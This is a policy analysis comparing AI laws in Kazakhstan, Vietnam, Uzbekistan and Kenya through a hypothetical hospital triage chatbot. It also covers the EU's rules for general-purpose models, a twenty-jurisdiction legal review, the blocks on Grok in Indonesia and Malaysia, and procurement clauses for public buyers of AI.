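Of the four laws, Vietnam's sets out most clearly who has which duties. The developer trains or builds the AI and controls its parameters. The provider puts a system on the market under its own name, whoever built it. The deployer uses the system in its professional work. One company can have more than one of these roles.

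In a hypothetical case, an American frontier developer trains a general-purpose model. A software firm in Singapore uses it to build a triage chatbot, which sorts hospital patients by urgency, and sells the chatbot under its own name. A public hospital puts the chatbot on tablets in its waiting room. Patients type in their symptoms, and the chatbot tells them to see a doctor now, wait, or go home. It sends home a woman who is having a heart attack. In Vietnam's terms, the American company is the developer, the Singaporean firm is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer.

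### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's law, which took effect on 18 January 2026, sets three risk levels based on what would happen if a system's work were disrupted or stopped. The risk is minimal if users would hardly notice, medium if people would work less efficiently or suffer moral or material damage, and high if the result could be an emergency or serious consequences for such things as defence, the economy or people's lives. The system's "owner" or "holder" chooses the level, but neither word is among the law's fifteen defined terms. In the example, the Singaporean firm presumably owns the chatbot, and the hospital might be its holder.

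These definitions fit triage badly because the chatbot's worst failure is giving a wrong answer while running normally. If it stopped running, nurses would sort patients themselves and the queue would get longer, so the owner could honestly classify it as medium-risk. A court might decide that "disruption" includes wrong answers, which would make the chatbot high-risk, but the owner classifies it long before any court reviews the case.

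At every level, owners and holders must manage risks and review them at least once a year, protect the system against failures and intruders, keep documents in proportion to its impact, and give users support. The high-risk level adds less than one might expect. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, by Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), lawyers at the Kazakh firm Aequitas, explains that an audit is mandatory for high-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure. Others need one only to join the list of "trusted" systems that each sector's ministry publishes. Auditors follow the ordinary rules for information systems and also check whether the owner used training data lawfully and whether the system has any banned functions. These checks might not reveal that the chatbot misses heart attacks.

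The banned functions include:

- manipulating people so that they cannot make an informed decision;
- exploiting a person's age, disability or social position to cause harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour, unless another law allows it;
- using biometric data to sort people by race, politics or religion in order to discriminate;
- detecting someone's emotions without consent, again unless another law allows it.

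Under the ban on detecting emotions, the hospital would need patients' consent if a later version of the chatbot judged distress from their voices.

The hospital must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and patients can refuse to use the chatbot unless another law requires them to. The woman with the heart attack would have to seek compensation under the Civil Code. Khamidullina and Greshnikov point out that the code has no provisions on AI, so she would normally have to prove an unlawful act, fault and a direct causal link. They think it "virtually impossible" to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault when the harm comes from machine learning. She might have a stronger claim that the hospital chose an unsuitable tool or left no human in charge, since Khamidullina and Greshnikov give similar mistakes as examples of an owner's fault.

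President Tokayev also signed a companion law amending other acts, according to Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*. The Code of Administrative Offences sets the penalties. Khamidullina and Greshnikov do not consider the fines significant for medium and large businesses, and expect bad publicity to hurt a bank or telephone company more than the fines would.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed Law 134/2025/QH15 on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It covers foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam, but not AI used only for defence, security or cryptography. LuatVietnam's English text, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), defines a high-risk system as one that could cause significant damage to life, health, rights or national security. A wrong answer from the triage chatbot could cause such damage, so the chatbot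 is almost certainly high-risk. Medium-risk systems are those that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI.

The Singaporean firm classifies its own chatbot, as the owner would in Kazakhstan, but Vietnam also requires it to justify the classification in a file and send the result to the Ministry of Science and Technology before the chatbot goes into service. The hospital can rely on the firm's classification. If the hospital changes the chatbot in a way that adds risk, such as by connecting it to the system that books ambulances, the hospital and the firm must classify it again.

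A high-risk system then needs a conformity assessment, which confirms that the provider manages risks, controls the quality of its data, keeps technical documents and logs, and has designed the system so that people can supervise it and step in. The prime minister lists the systems that need a certificate from a registered assessment body. If triage tools are on the list, the Singaporean firm needs that certificate and also a commercial presence or authorised representative in Vietnam. If they aren't, the firm can assess itself and needs only a legal contact point there. The requirement that important AI applications in essential sectors run on national AI infrastructure could matter more. The prime minister lists these applications separately. A chatbot that sends every question to a server in the United States could not meet this requirement unless the developer allowed someone to run the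 model in Vietnam.

When the chatbot sends the woman home, the hospital must record and report the incident. The Singaporean firm and the American developer must urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also demand a suspension.

As the deployer of a high-risk system, the hospital must also compensate an injured patient, even if everyone has followed the rules. It can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to that. This helps the patient, who does not have to work out which company made the mistake. It is worse for a provincial hospital, which is unlikely to persuade a Silicon Valley company to add this to its standard contract. The law encourages, but does not require, providers and deployers to buy liability insurance.

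The law allows extra time only for systems that were already running on 1 March 2026. Most have until 1 March 2027, and those in health care, education and finance have until 1 September 2027. The hospital and the Singaporean firm therefore have eighteen months to comply if the chatbot was installed in February 2026, but no extra time if it was installed in April. The sectors where mistakes do the most damage get the longest delay, probably because they have the most to change. During the delay, the authorities can stop a system that could cause serious damage.

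About half of the law's 35 articles leave the details to the government or its ministries, including the criteria for risk levels, the form of labels, the procedure for reporting incidents and the fines. The implementing decrees and the prime minister's lists therefore determine how strict the law is. Without an amendment from the National Assembly, a ministry could make the law demanding or very easy to comply with.

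### Uzbekistan

Uzbekistan regulates AI through amendments to existing legislation, not a separate AI law, and does not sort AI systems by risk level. Law ZRU-1115 of 21 January 2026 adds AI rules to the 2003 Law on Informatization and the Code on Administrative Liability. Its main safeguard bars anyone from relying solely on an AI system's conclusions when making a legally significant decision that affects human rights and freedoms. Website owners, including bloggers, must also prevent others from using their pages to process personal data unlawfully with AI.

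It is debatable whether sending a patient home is a "legally significant decision". The ethics rules of the Ministry of Digital Technologies, issued on 14 March and in force since 17 June 2026, settle the question for hospitals. As the law firm Vakhidov & Partners explains in *Amendments and Additions Introduced to the Law “On Personal Data”*, the rules forbid exclusive reliance on AI in health care decisions, among them diagnosis, choice of treatment and analysis of medical images. (These are the rules that Uzbekistan's AI strategy had called for, so the ministry did deliver them, a few months after the draft was due.)

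A hospital manager can understand this rule in one reading, and an inspector can check compliance in an afternoon by asking who decided to send the woman home. If no person did, the hospital broke the rule. But the rule is also easy to satisfy on paper. A nurse who taps "confirm" on two hundred recommendations in a shift complies with it, despite probably having stopped reading them by the thirtieth.

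The ethics rules require developers and implementers of AI to make their algorithms transparent, prevent bias, publish guidelines for users and warn them that answers may be wrong. The only new fine, however, is for using AI to process or spread personal data unlawfully. The fine is up to 41.2 million soums (about $3,400), according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the authorities also confiscate the equipment. Vakhidov & Partners mention no penalty for breaking the ethics rules. The hospital could therefore be fined for leaking the woman's symptoms, but any punishment for sending her home would have to come from ordinary medical law.

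Another change in 2026 made the chatbot much easier to offer. Uzbekistan used to require companies to store all personal data of its citizens inside the country, which was awkward for a product that runs on foreign servers. Since a law of 26 March, the requirement covers only biometric data, genetic data and the data of telecoms customers. Companies can send other data abroad if the destination is on an approved list, if they adopt standard contract clauses that meet official requirements, or if they follow recognised international standards. The Cabinet had not yet approved the list when Vakhidov & Partners wrote, so the Singaporean firm would have to use one of the other two routes.

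### Kenya

Kenya has no AI law. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published on 19 February 2026, would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The commissioner, rather than the seller, would assign each AI system to one of four risk levels, from minimal to "unacceptable". The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) lists health care among the high-risk sectors, so the Singaporean firm could not get its chatbot classified at a lower level.

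Before deployment, both the firm and the hospital would have to assess the chatbot's risks and its effects on human rights, keep records of their data and make the chatbot's decisions explainable. The commissioner would review these assessments for public hospitals and enter the chatbot in a public register. A qualified person would have to be able to override the chatbot. If it threatened triage nurses' jobs, the firm would also have to assess the job losses and consider retraining.

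Deploying a high-risk system without the risk assessment would be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to five million shillings (about $39,000), up to two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew and failed to act with due diligence would also be guilty. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) also describes fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, but the Senate's digest lists only fixed sums. The difference matters because a $39,000 fine could close a small Kenyan company but would be trivial for a frontier developer.

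The Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill in October because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that a national policy come first. The bill is still formally pending. Mzalendo's online tracker entry, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), places it at the second reading with no recorded vote.

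For now, a hospital in Nairobi could install the chatbot under the Data Protection Act of 2019 and existing health care rules. The Act has provisions on automated decisions, but unless the health care rules require it, no one has to assess, before patients use the chatbot, whether it can recognise a heart attack.

### What the company that trained the model must do

The table shows how the four countries' laws apply to the chatbot. The American developer has the fewest duties in every country except possibly Kenya.

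| | Kazakhstan | Vietnam | Uzbekistan | Kenya (bill only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk level | Owner or holder | Singaporean firm, which notifies the ministry | No risk levels | AI Commissioner |
| Before the first patient | Risk management, documents | Classification file, notification, conformity assessment | User guidelines, warning about errors | Risk and human rights assessments |
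| Human control | Continuous control by owner, holder or user | People must be able to step in | A person must make the final decision | A qualified person must be able to override |
| After harm to a patient | Patient must prove fault | Hospital compensates first | New fine covers only data misuse | Prosecution if nobody assessed the risk |
| American developer | General responsibility according to its role | Must help to fix, suspend or recall after a serious incident | Unclear unless it works in Uzbekistan | Possibly the full duties of a provider |

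Kazakhstan's law has no developer role, so the developer's position is unclear. Khamidullina and Greshnikov see this as a serious gap. They say the responsibility of a supplier such as OpenAI cannot be separated from that of the local integrator and the Kazakh owner. The law still makes everyone involved in creating or operating a system responsible according to their role, so they expect courts to hold developers liable on general grounds.

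Two Kazakh rules concern training. Companies may train models on an author's work only if the author has not prohibited it in machine-readable form. Khamidullina and Greshnikov also describe a ban on building databases by indiscriminately collecting personal data from public sources. Read broadly, these rules would cover how almost every large language model was trained. But the training happened in another country, and neither rule would improve the chatbot's ability to recognize a heart attack.

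Vietnam's law names the developer and gives it substantial duties after a serious incident, but the longer list of high-risk duties, including documentation and risk management, falls on the provider. The American company would take on all of these if it sold the chatbot to the hospital under its own name. As the supplier of a model inside someone else's product, it has no stated duty to tell the Singaporean firm how it trained or tested the model. The firm has to compile technical documents about a system whose most important component it can't inspect. Vietnamese inspectors can ask organisations for training data and logs, although elsewhere the law protects source code, parameters and trade secrets. A developer in California seems unlikely to hand over its training data because of an incident in one hospital.

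Uzbekistan's ethics rules apply to people and companies that develop, introduce or use AI "within the territory". The Singaporean firm is probably covered because it introduces the chatbot there, while the American developer did its work elsewhere.

The Kenyan bill might have applied to the American company. Clause-by-clause comments by the Nairobi law firm Oraro show that the bill defines a "provider" as a person who develops AI, whereas Vietnam's definition depends on whose name is on the product. Under the Kenyan wording, the company could have to carry out the risk assessment, and its directors could in theory face prison in Kenya. It is doubtful that the drafters intended this.

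### Supervisors and enforcement so far

Most of these rules are less than a year old, and enforcement is best documented in Kazakhstan. In June 2026, five months after the Kazakh law took effect, Khamidullina and Greshnikov wrote that the country's case law was well developed on personal data but undeveloped on AI. They add that Kazakh courts often hold companies liable over personal data, so the first penalties for misuse of AI may well come from personal data cases.

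Neither the Kazakh nor the Vietnamese law sets staffing levels or a budget for supervision. In Vietnam, the Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for supervision, with provincial authorities responsible locally. The law requires periodic inspections of high-risk systems and checks medium-risk ones through sample tests, reports or independent assessments. This work requires people who can read an AI company's technical file, and they are scarce. Kenya's commissioner would have needed a master's degree, ten years in a relevant field and ten years in management, requirements that few people in Nairobi can meet.

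The supervisors also have an interest in adoption. For example, the law that makes Uzbekistan's Ministry of Digital Technologies the regulator also requires it to attract investment in AI. Kenya's bill would have set up a separate, legally independent office to avoid this, though the president could have removed the commissioner for "incompetence" on a minister's recommendation. The office could also have accepted gifts and donations, so it would have needed a firm rule against taking money from AI companies.

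Enforcement also depends on companies knowing that they have duties. One writer on the Astana Hub site believes that most Kazakh companies still do not know the AI law applies to them. A clinic that thinks it has only bought software, for example, may well be unaware of it.

### Objections and replies

Critics in Kazakhstan focus on what the law leaves undefined. In Uzbekistan, the more common problem is that the rules require something nobody can provide. The ethics rules require an AI system's logic, key criteria and data sources to be explainable, but the companies that train large language models cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. If the ministry enforced this strictly, it would have to ban almost every modern chatbot. Otherwise, inspectors will be able to interpret the rule however they want. A longer consultation might have revealed this problem. Digital Policy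 Alert's *Ministry of Digital Technologies opened consultation on draft rules* shows that the public had from 2 to 12 December 2025 to respond.

Self-classification is weak because the company that rates its product's risk must also meet the requirements that follow from the rating. Vietnam addresses this reasonably by requiring the company to put its reasons in writing and notify the ministry. If inspectors find a dishonest classification, they can demand a new one or suspend the system. Kazakhstan's law contains no general duty to notify anyone of the level chosen, so officials may first learn that a hospital rated its chatbot "minimal" after something has gone wrong. Kenya's alternative would remove the conflict of interest by having one new office classify systems for the whole economy, but hospitals could wait a long time for an answer.

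The strongest complaints concern the burden on local firms. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect small Kazakh businesses in particular to face extra costs for documents, risk management and sometimes audits, while the fines do little to deter larger ones. In Kenya, a critic in The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* warned that small projects could fall under rules meant for billion-dollar companies. Ngugi notes that Kenyan start-ups mostly adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education, all of which are on the bill's high-risk list. Two graduates with an app that identifies maize diseases would need the same assessments as a hospital chatbot.

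Vietnam tries to reduce the cost of compliance without removing the duties. Start-ups and small companies can get help paying for conformity assessments, as well as free sample files, self-assessment tools and training. Companies can also test products in a regulatory sandbox, where the state supervises the test and relaxes some rules, and officials can later count the results towards the assessment. Whether this is enough depends on how much the government spends. Kazakhstan's lawmakers kept the duties fairly light from the start, and Khamidullina and Greshnikov approve of their decision not to make companies reveal source code. They also argue that clear rules attract investors, which is the usual official argument for having an AI law.

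Kenya's committee largely accepted the critics' case. It could have asked for a shorter high-risk list and lower fines for small firms, which would have dealt with much of the complaint while keeping the duty to assess hospital systems. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (Latif, 2026), a University of Nairobi briefing on the 2026 bill despite its title, instead criticizes the bill for doing too little, because it covers AI's effects on individuals but overlooks its effects on the country as a whole. Ngugi thinks the committee's worries are well founded but that the gap in the law is real. Petitioners also saw a gap before the bill appeared. According to iAfrica, they argued in the High Court that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality, and the court issued an order on 6 February.

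## Whether national rules change models built abroad

None of the laws in force in Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Uzbekistan would make the American developer in the hospital example retrain its model. A law can still change a product in countries it does not cover if a company finds it easier to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to track where it applies. The European Union has had this effect on foreign companies more than once, so it is the most likely market to change AI models built elsewhere. If EU rules do not change those models, a smaller state's rules are unlikely to.

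### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the influence of European rules on products sold elsewhere the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper, according to *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For example, a toy maker might remove a chemical from its paint to satisfy European rules, then sell the safer toy in Nairobi too because a second production line for the old paint isn't worth keeping.

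Almada, in the Network Law Review, lists five conditions for the Brussels effect. Companies must want to be in the EU market, and the EU must be able to design and impose its rules. The rules must be strict enough that a product meeting them will probably pass elsewhere. Regulation must not drive demand away, and companies must be unable to split the product into separate European and non-European versions. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, doubts that AI meets the last two conditions.

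For a developer, the argument comes down to three premises:

1. The market is worth more to the developer than the cost of complying.
2. Complying means changing the model, because documents alone won't do.
3. One version for the whole world is cheaper than two.

A national rule changes a foreign developer's model worldwide only if three conditions hold. The developer must want access to the country's market enough to comply, or it will leave. The rule must require changes to the model itself, or the developer will just send paperwork. Changing the model everywhere must also be more practical than maintaining a separate version for that country, or the developer will make a local version.

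The first premise is fairly safe for the EU, with its 450 million consumers. It is much weaker for the four states, as the revenue-share calculation showed, and copying European penalties would not help them. The EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for the hypothetical developer that earns $50 billion a year. If a state that accounts for 0.1% of that revenue adopted the same ceiling, its maximum fine would be thirty times what the developer earned there in a year. The developer would leave rather than pay, so in practice the largest penalty the state can impose is the loss of its market.

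Whether the second premise holds depends on the rule. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) considers what happens when customers adapt a general model to a high-risk use, as the Singaporean firm does with its triage chatbot. If the firm cannot build a lawful chatbot on a model that doesn't meet the rules, it may require compliance in its contract with the developer. But if the firm can fix the problem with its own instructions, filters or extra training, the developer doesn't need to change the model. The developer can also forbid high-risk uses in its terms of service, in which case the hospital loses the chatbot and the model stays the same.

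The third premise is a comparison of two costs. A developer that has decided to stay in the strict market will sell one version everywhere if keeping a second version would cost more each year than the sales it would lose in other countries because the strict version refuses requests or answers more slowly. For example, if a separately trained model costs $100 million a year to maintain and the strict version would lose $30 million of sales elsewhere, the developer will sell only the strict version. If it can instead satisfy the rule with a $2 million filter that its engineers switch on by country, it will keep two versions.

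A large market gives a developer a reason to comply with a country's strict rules, but whether the resulting change spreads to other countries depends on how easily engineers can confine it to that one.

### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as the triage chatbot, and for general-purpose models. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The strictest apply to models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of these models must carry out adversarial testing, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them.

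Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to write a safety framework, evaluate a model before release and send the AI Office a report on it. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and to protect it from theft. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes a promise to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as the company's own. Schwab and colleagues, however, judge that the EU's arrangements do not require outside testers.

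The Code has less legal weight than its detail suggests. Developers can use it to demonstrate compliance, but Schwab and colleagues explain that only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and nobody has yet written one for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry, so this one binds only the companies that sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were on the European Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

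Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

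A week before enforcement began, the EU loosened other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). It postponed many duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It also added new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*) and made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a model from the same company (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026).

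The EU postponed rules for people who use AI in hospitals and banks but kept its schedule for the frontier developer rules, which are the most likely to change a model. But by December 2026 the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months. Leicht thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that the Office has too few resources for its job, which could leave developers to decide how the Code works in practice.

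### Paperwork or a different model

The main objection to a Brussels effect in AI is that developers can comply with EU rules in Europe without doing so elsewhere. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compares the AI Act with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in an April 2026 article summarised by Schwab and colleagues. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collected and stored personal data, and after that it made no sense to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents around it, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum. This adds little cost because the expensive part, training the model, is already done.

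Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because rules on reducing their risks might eventually force developers to change the model itself. For that to happen, the EU would have to specify its requirements early enough to influence training.

In an October 2025 piece for the ILINA Program, an AI safety research programme in Nairobi, Iradukunda had already argued that the Code of Practice meets this condition. As Schwab and colleagues report it, the argument is that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model, not to the systems built on it, and that customising a model for each market costs too much, so signatories will follow the Code worldwide.

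I think the disagreement shrinks if one takes the Code's measures separately.

The model report is the easiest requirement to limit to one jurisdiction, since a developer can send it only to Brussels. Protection against theft is the hardest to limit, because a stolen model can cause harm anywhere, so security required by one country also protects others.

A developer cannot test a model for Europe alone, because the model's ability to help with weapons is the same in every country, but the developer can respond to the results in Europe alone by delaying the release there. Removing dangerous material from the training data changes the model for everyone, while a filter between the user and the model is something developers can switch off in particular countries. So Iradukunda is probably right about security and much of the testing, and Christoph about documents and filters.

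Even a measure that a developer cannot limit to Europe counts as European influence only if the developer would not have taken it anyway, and some developers tested and guarded their models before the Code existed. The Code should have more effect on less careful developers. AI Frontiers notes that several companies had published no safety framework, and that many of the documents released with models left out safety evaluations. The best evidence of influence would be a developer that changed a model worldwide and gave the Code as its reason. Schwab and colleagues studied legal texts and did not look for such a case.

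Documentation required by one government could still be useful to others. Christoph (2026) proposed in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the EU's AI Office require a standard summary of each evaluation, covering the version tested, how much access the testers had, the hazards they looked for and the statistical methods they used. A regulator in another country could read the summary and decide whether to rely on it. A Kenyan ministry could ask for the same document, and the developer would supply it with almost no extra work. The ministry would learn more about the model without changing it.

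Iradukunda suggests a more ambitious use of the EU's powers. A state could keep its own database of serious incidents, sorted by the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office. The Office can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, so a Kenyan finding could lead to EU enforcement if the Office chose to act. Schwab and colleagues warn that in such arrangements the partner with more resources tends to set the agenda.

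Legislatures outside the EU that copied the AI Act have mostly copied its rules for high-risk systems, which do not regulate models themselves. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators, naming Peru and the drafts in Canada and Brazil. A longer list would include Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which copied the high-risk rules. Among the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only South Korea adopted anything like the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

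### What twenty jurisdictions put into law

Schwab and colleagues did the broadest review of whether states without frontier developers have tried to regulate AI models themselves. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or dealt with a risk specific to such models. Loss of human control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks.

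This left 101 documents. The team worked from the full texts and recorded every section that belonged to one of four areas, noting who has the duty, when it applies and whether it is legally binding. An AI model, Claude Opus, proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original. If a completed search found nothing in an area, the team recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

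The team found 382 provisions, 85 of them (22%) in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions. The totals are a poor guide to the duties that developers face. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions, for example, are in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

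| Area | What the team found | What binds the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risk | Provisions in sixteen jurisdictions; fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the result to an authority | Duties across the whole economy in the EU and South Korea only |
| Evaluating and verifying | 136 provisions, six of them binding; 90 involve self-assessment | One duty in the EU and one in South Korea |
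| Prohibiting and monitoring | 127 prohibitions, 56% of which name no way to detect a breach | Few: 90 target a use of AI and 24 a capability, and about a fifth of those 24 are binding |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions, three with both a deadline and a penalty | Duties in the EU only |

The paper finds that South Korea is the only country outside the EU that imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, through Article 30 of its 2025 AI Framework Act. The paper's abstract is slightly inaccurate in stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes one.

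South Korea has also defined its own class of very large models. To belong to it, a model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations, be state of the art and meet a severity test. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's 10^25, so a developer that sells in both places would have to test such a model for the EU anyway. The class gives South Korea its own legal rights but probably leads to few extra tests.

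Kenya has provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any. Its AI bill would require providers to assess systemic risks and would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Schwab and colleagues group it with draft laws in Brazil, Chile and Nigeria as the only texts outside the EU that would together bind providers to evaluate models, assess systemic risk and report incidents. They observe that countries with smaller AI industries are drafting the strictest duties while richer ones prefer voluntary guidance, but leave open whether industry size and strictness are connected. One possible explanation is that a government with no AI companies to protect has less to lose from a strict draft. A Kenyan committee worried about local start-ups rejected the bill in October, after the study ended, which suggests that even a small industry can be enough to stop a strict bill.

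The study records what documents require, not what people do, and the two can differ a great deal. A Japanese expert told the team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding provisions. The EU does best partly because the team based its four areas on European and other international texts. The team chose the sample deliberately, so its percentages don't represent the world as a whole.

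In the study's sample, only the EU requires developers to report serious incidents. Vietnam, which is outside the sample, also requires this, and might be an exception if its AI law met the study's test for inclusion.

### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

Most smaller states have no such duty to enforce, but any government that controls its internet providers can block a product. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*, Associated Press).

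People on Musk's social network X had been asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in revealing clothes, and some of its images showed scantily clad children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026 and judged their replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance", according to Fortune (2026). Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026).

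xAI's first change came before either block. It announced on 8 January that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images, according to Nangoy (2026), in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*. The blocks therefore cannot have caused it, although Malaysia's first notice might have contributed. In the middle of January, after the blocks, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said that it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Both governments restored access within a few weeks.

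These were changes to the product. The paywall limited who could use the image tool, and the limits on editing most likely came from filters around the model. xAI may also have retrained the image model, but outsiders could not easily tell. The company had chosen to offer adult images, and its image generator came with a "spicy mode", according to The Nightly's *Malaysia and Indonesia block Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok* (2026). A company can switch off a mode like that without changing the model. The location-based block is a clear case of divisibility, because X applied a stricter rule only where the law required one.

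It is also doubtful that Indonesia and Malaysia caused the later change. By then Australia, the EU, Britain, India and France were scrutinizing Grok, and several of those markets are worth far more to Musk's companies. The timing fits pressure from larger governments as well as it fits the two blocks. At most, the evidence supports the view that the blocks added to existing pressure.

The blocks did work as domestic measures, though. Both states had strict laws against online pornography, and Indonesia had already used its law to charge foreign creators on the subscription site OnlyFans. The threat was believable because citizens could still use ChatGPT or Gemini and would lose little. Kazakhstan or Vietnam could block a minor chatbot tomorrow, and anyone could check that they had done it. Kenya would find it much harder to block ChatGPT, because so many Kenyans use it.

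### When the company withholds the product

Developers sometimes respond to regulation by withholding a model. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. The obstacle was reportedly data protection law, which limits how Meta can train on Europeans' posts, rather than the AI Act.

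Meta trained the models anyway and released them elsewhere in September 2024 as open-weight models. The licence for the multimodal versions gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based there. European rules had changed where Meta offered the models but apparently not the models themselves. The restriction was also partial, because the licence let Europeans use products that other companies had built with the models.

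Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Kuśmierz (2026), in *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*, presents this as an example of how developers adapt their releases to reduce systemic risk. Kuśmierz identifies no government rule behind the restriction, so it is not evidence that a state influenced development. Anthropic had its own reasons, since a model that can find security flaws can also help criminals exploit them.

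## Procurement standards: the state as a buyer of AI

A procurement standard is a condition that a public body sets for the AI it buys. A state that cannot make a foreign developer change its model can still set such conditions for its own hospitals, schools and ministries. Unlike a law that covers everyone who offers AI in the country, a procurement standard binds only the companies that want the contract, so private clinics can ignore it. A ministry rarely needs a new statute to set one, because ordinary purchasing law already lets it describe what it wants.

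Procurement also avoids the difficulty of collecting fines from foreign companies, because a ministry can withhold money it has not yet paid.

The main gap in procurement standards is that they don't cover free AI tools. A nurse who types a patient's symptoms into a free chatbot has bought nothing, so no procurement contract applies.

### The clauses a ministry can set

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has written one of the most detailed AI clauses so far. The clause covers contracts in which a large language model handles government data. It took effect on 19 October 2026, after two public drafts and considerable industry protest. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy its structure without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. The same advice suits government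 buyers with less bargaining power, such as a Kenyan ministry.

If the hospital chatbot example also includes a cloud company that runs the servers, alongside the Singaporean firm and the American developer, it shows which of the three could meet each condition.

| Clause | Singaporean firm | Cloud company | American developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test evidence before purchase | Yes, for the chatbot | No | Yes, for the underlying model |
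| Notice of model changes | Only what the developer tells it | Only if it controls which version runs | Yes |
| Incident notice | Yes, for wrong answers | Yes, for break-ins and outages | Yes, for faults it sees across customers |
| Audit and log access | Yes, for questions and answers | Yes, for who opened the data | Partly; it will keep the model's parameters secret |
| Data location | Only by choosing a suitable host | Yes, if it has a data centre there | Only by letting the model run there |
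| A human decision-maker | Can design the screens for it | No | No |
| Exit without lock-in | Yes, by exporting records | Yes, by returning and deleting data | Has little to do |

Testing before purchase is the most useful of these, and the hospital can do it without the developer's help. Suppose the health ministry has records of 40 patients who were having heart attacks, and the chatbot sends none of them home. A chatbot that misses 7% of heart attacks would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing that test. With 300 such records, a perfect score would rule out a miss rate above 1% with about 95% confidence. The test also needs patients with harmless complaints, because a chatbot that sends everybody to the doctor never misses a heart attack. GSA reserves the right to run its own automated tests, and its June draft did not require it to show sellers the questions, according to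 *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). A ministry could likewise keep its 300 records private.

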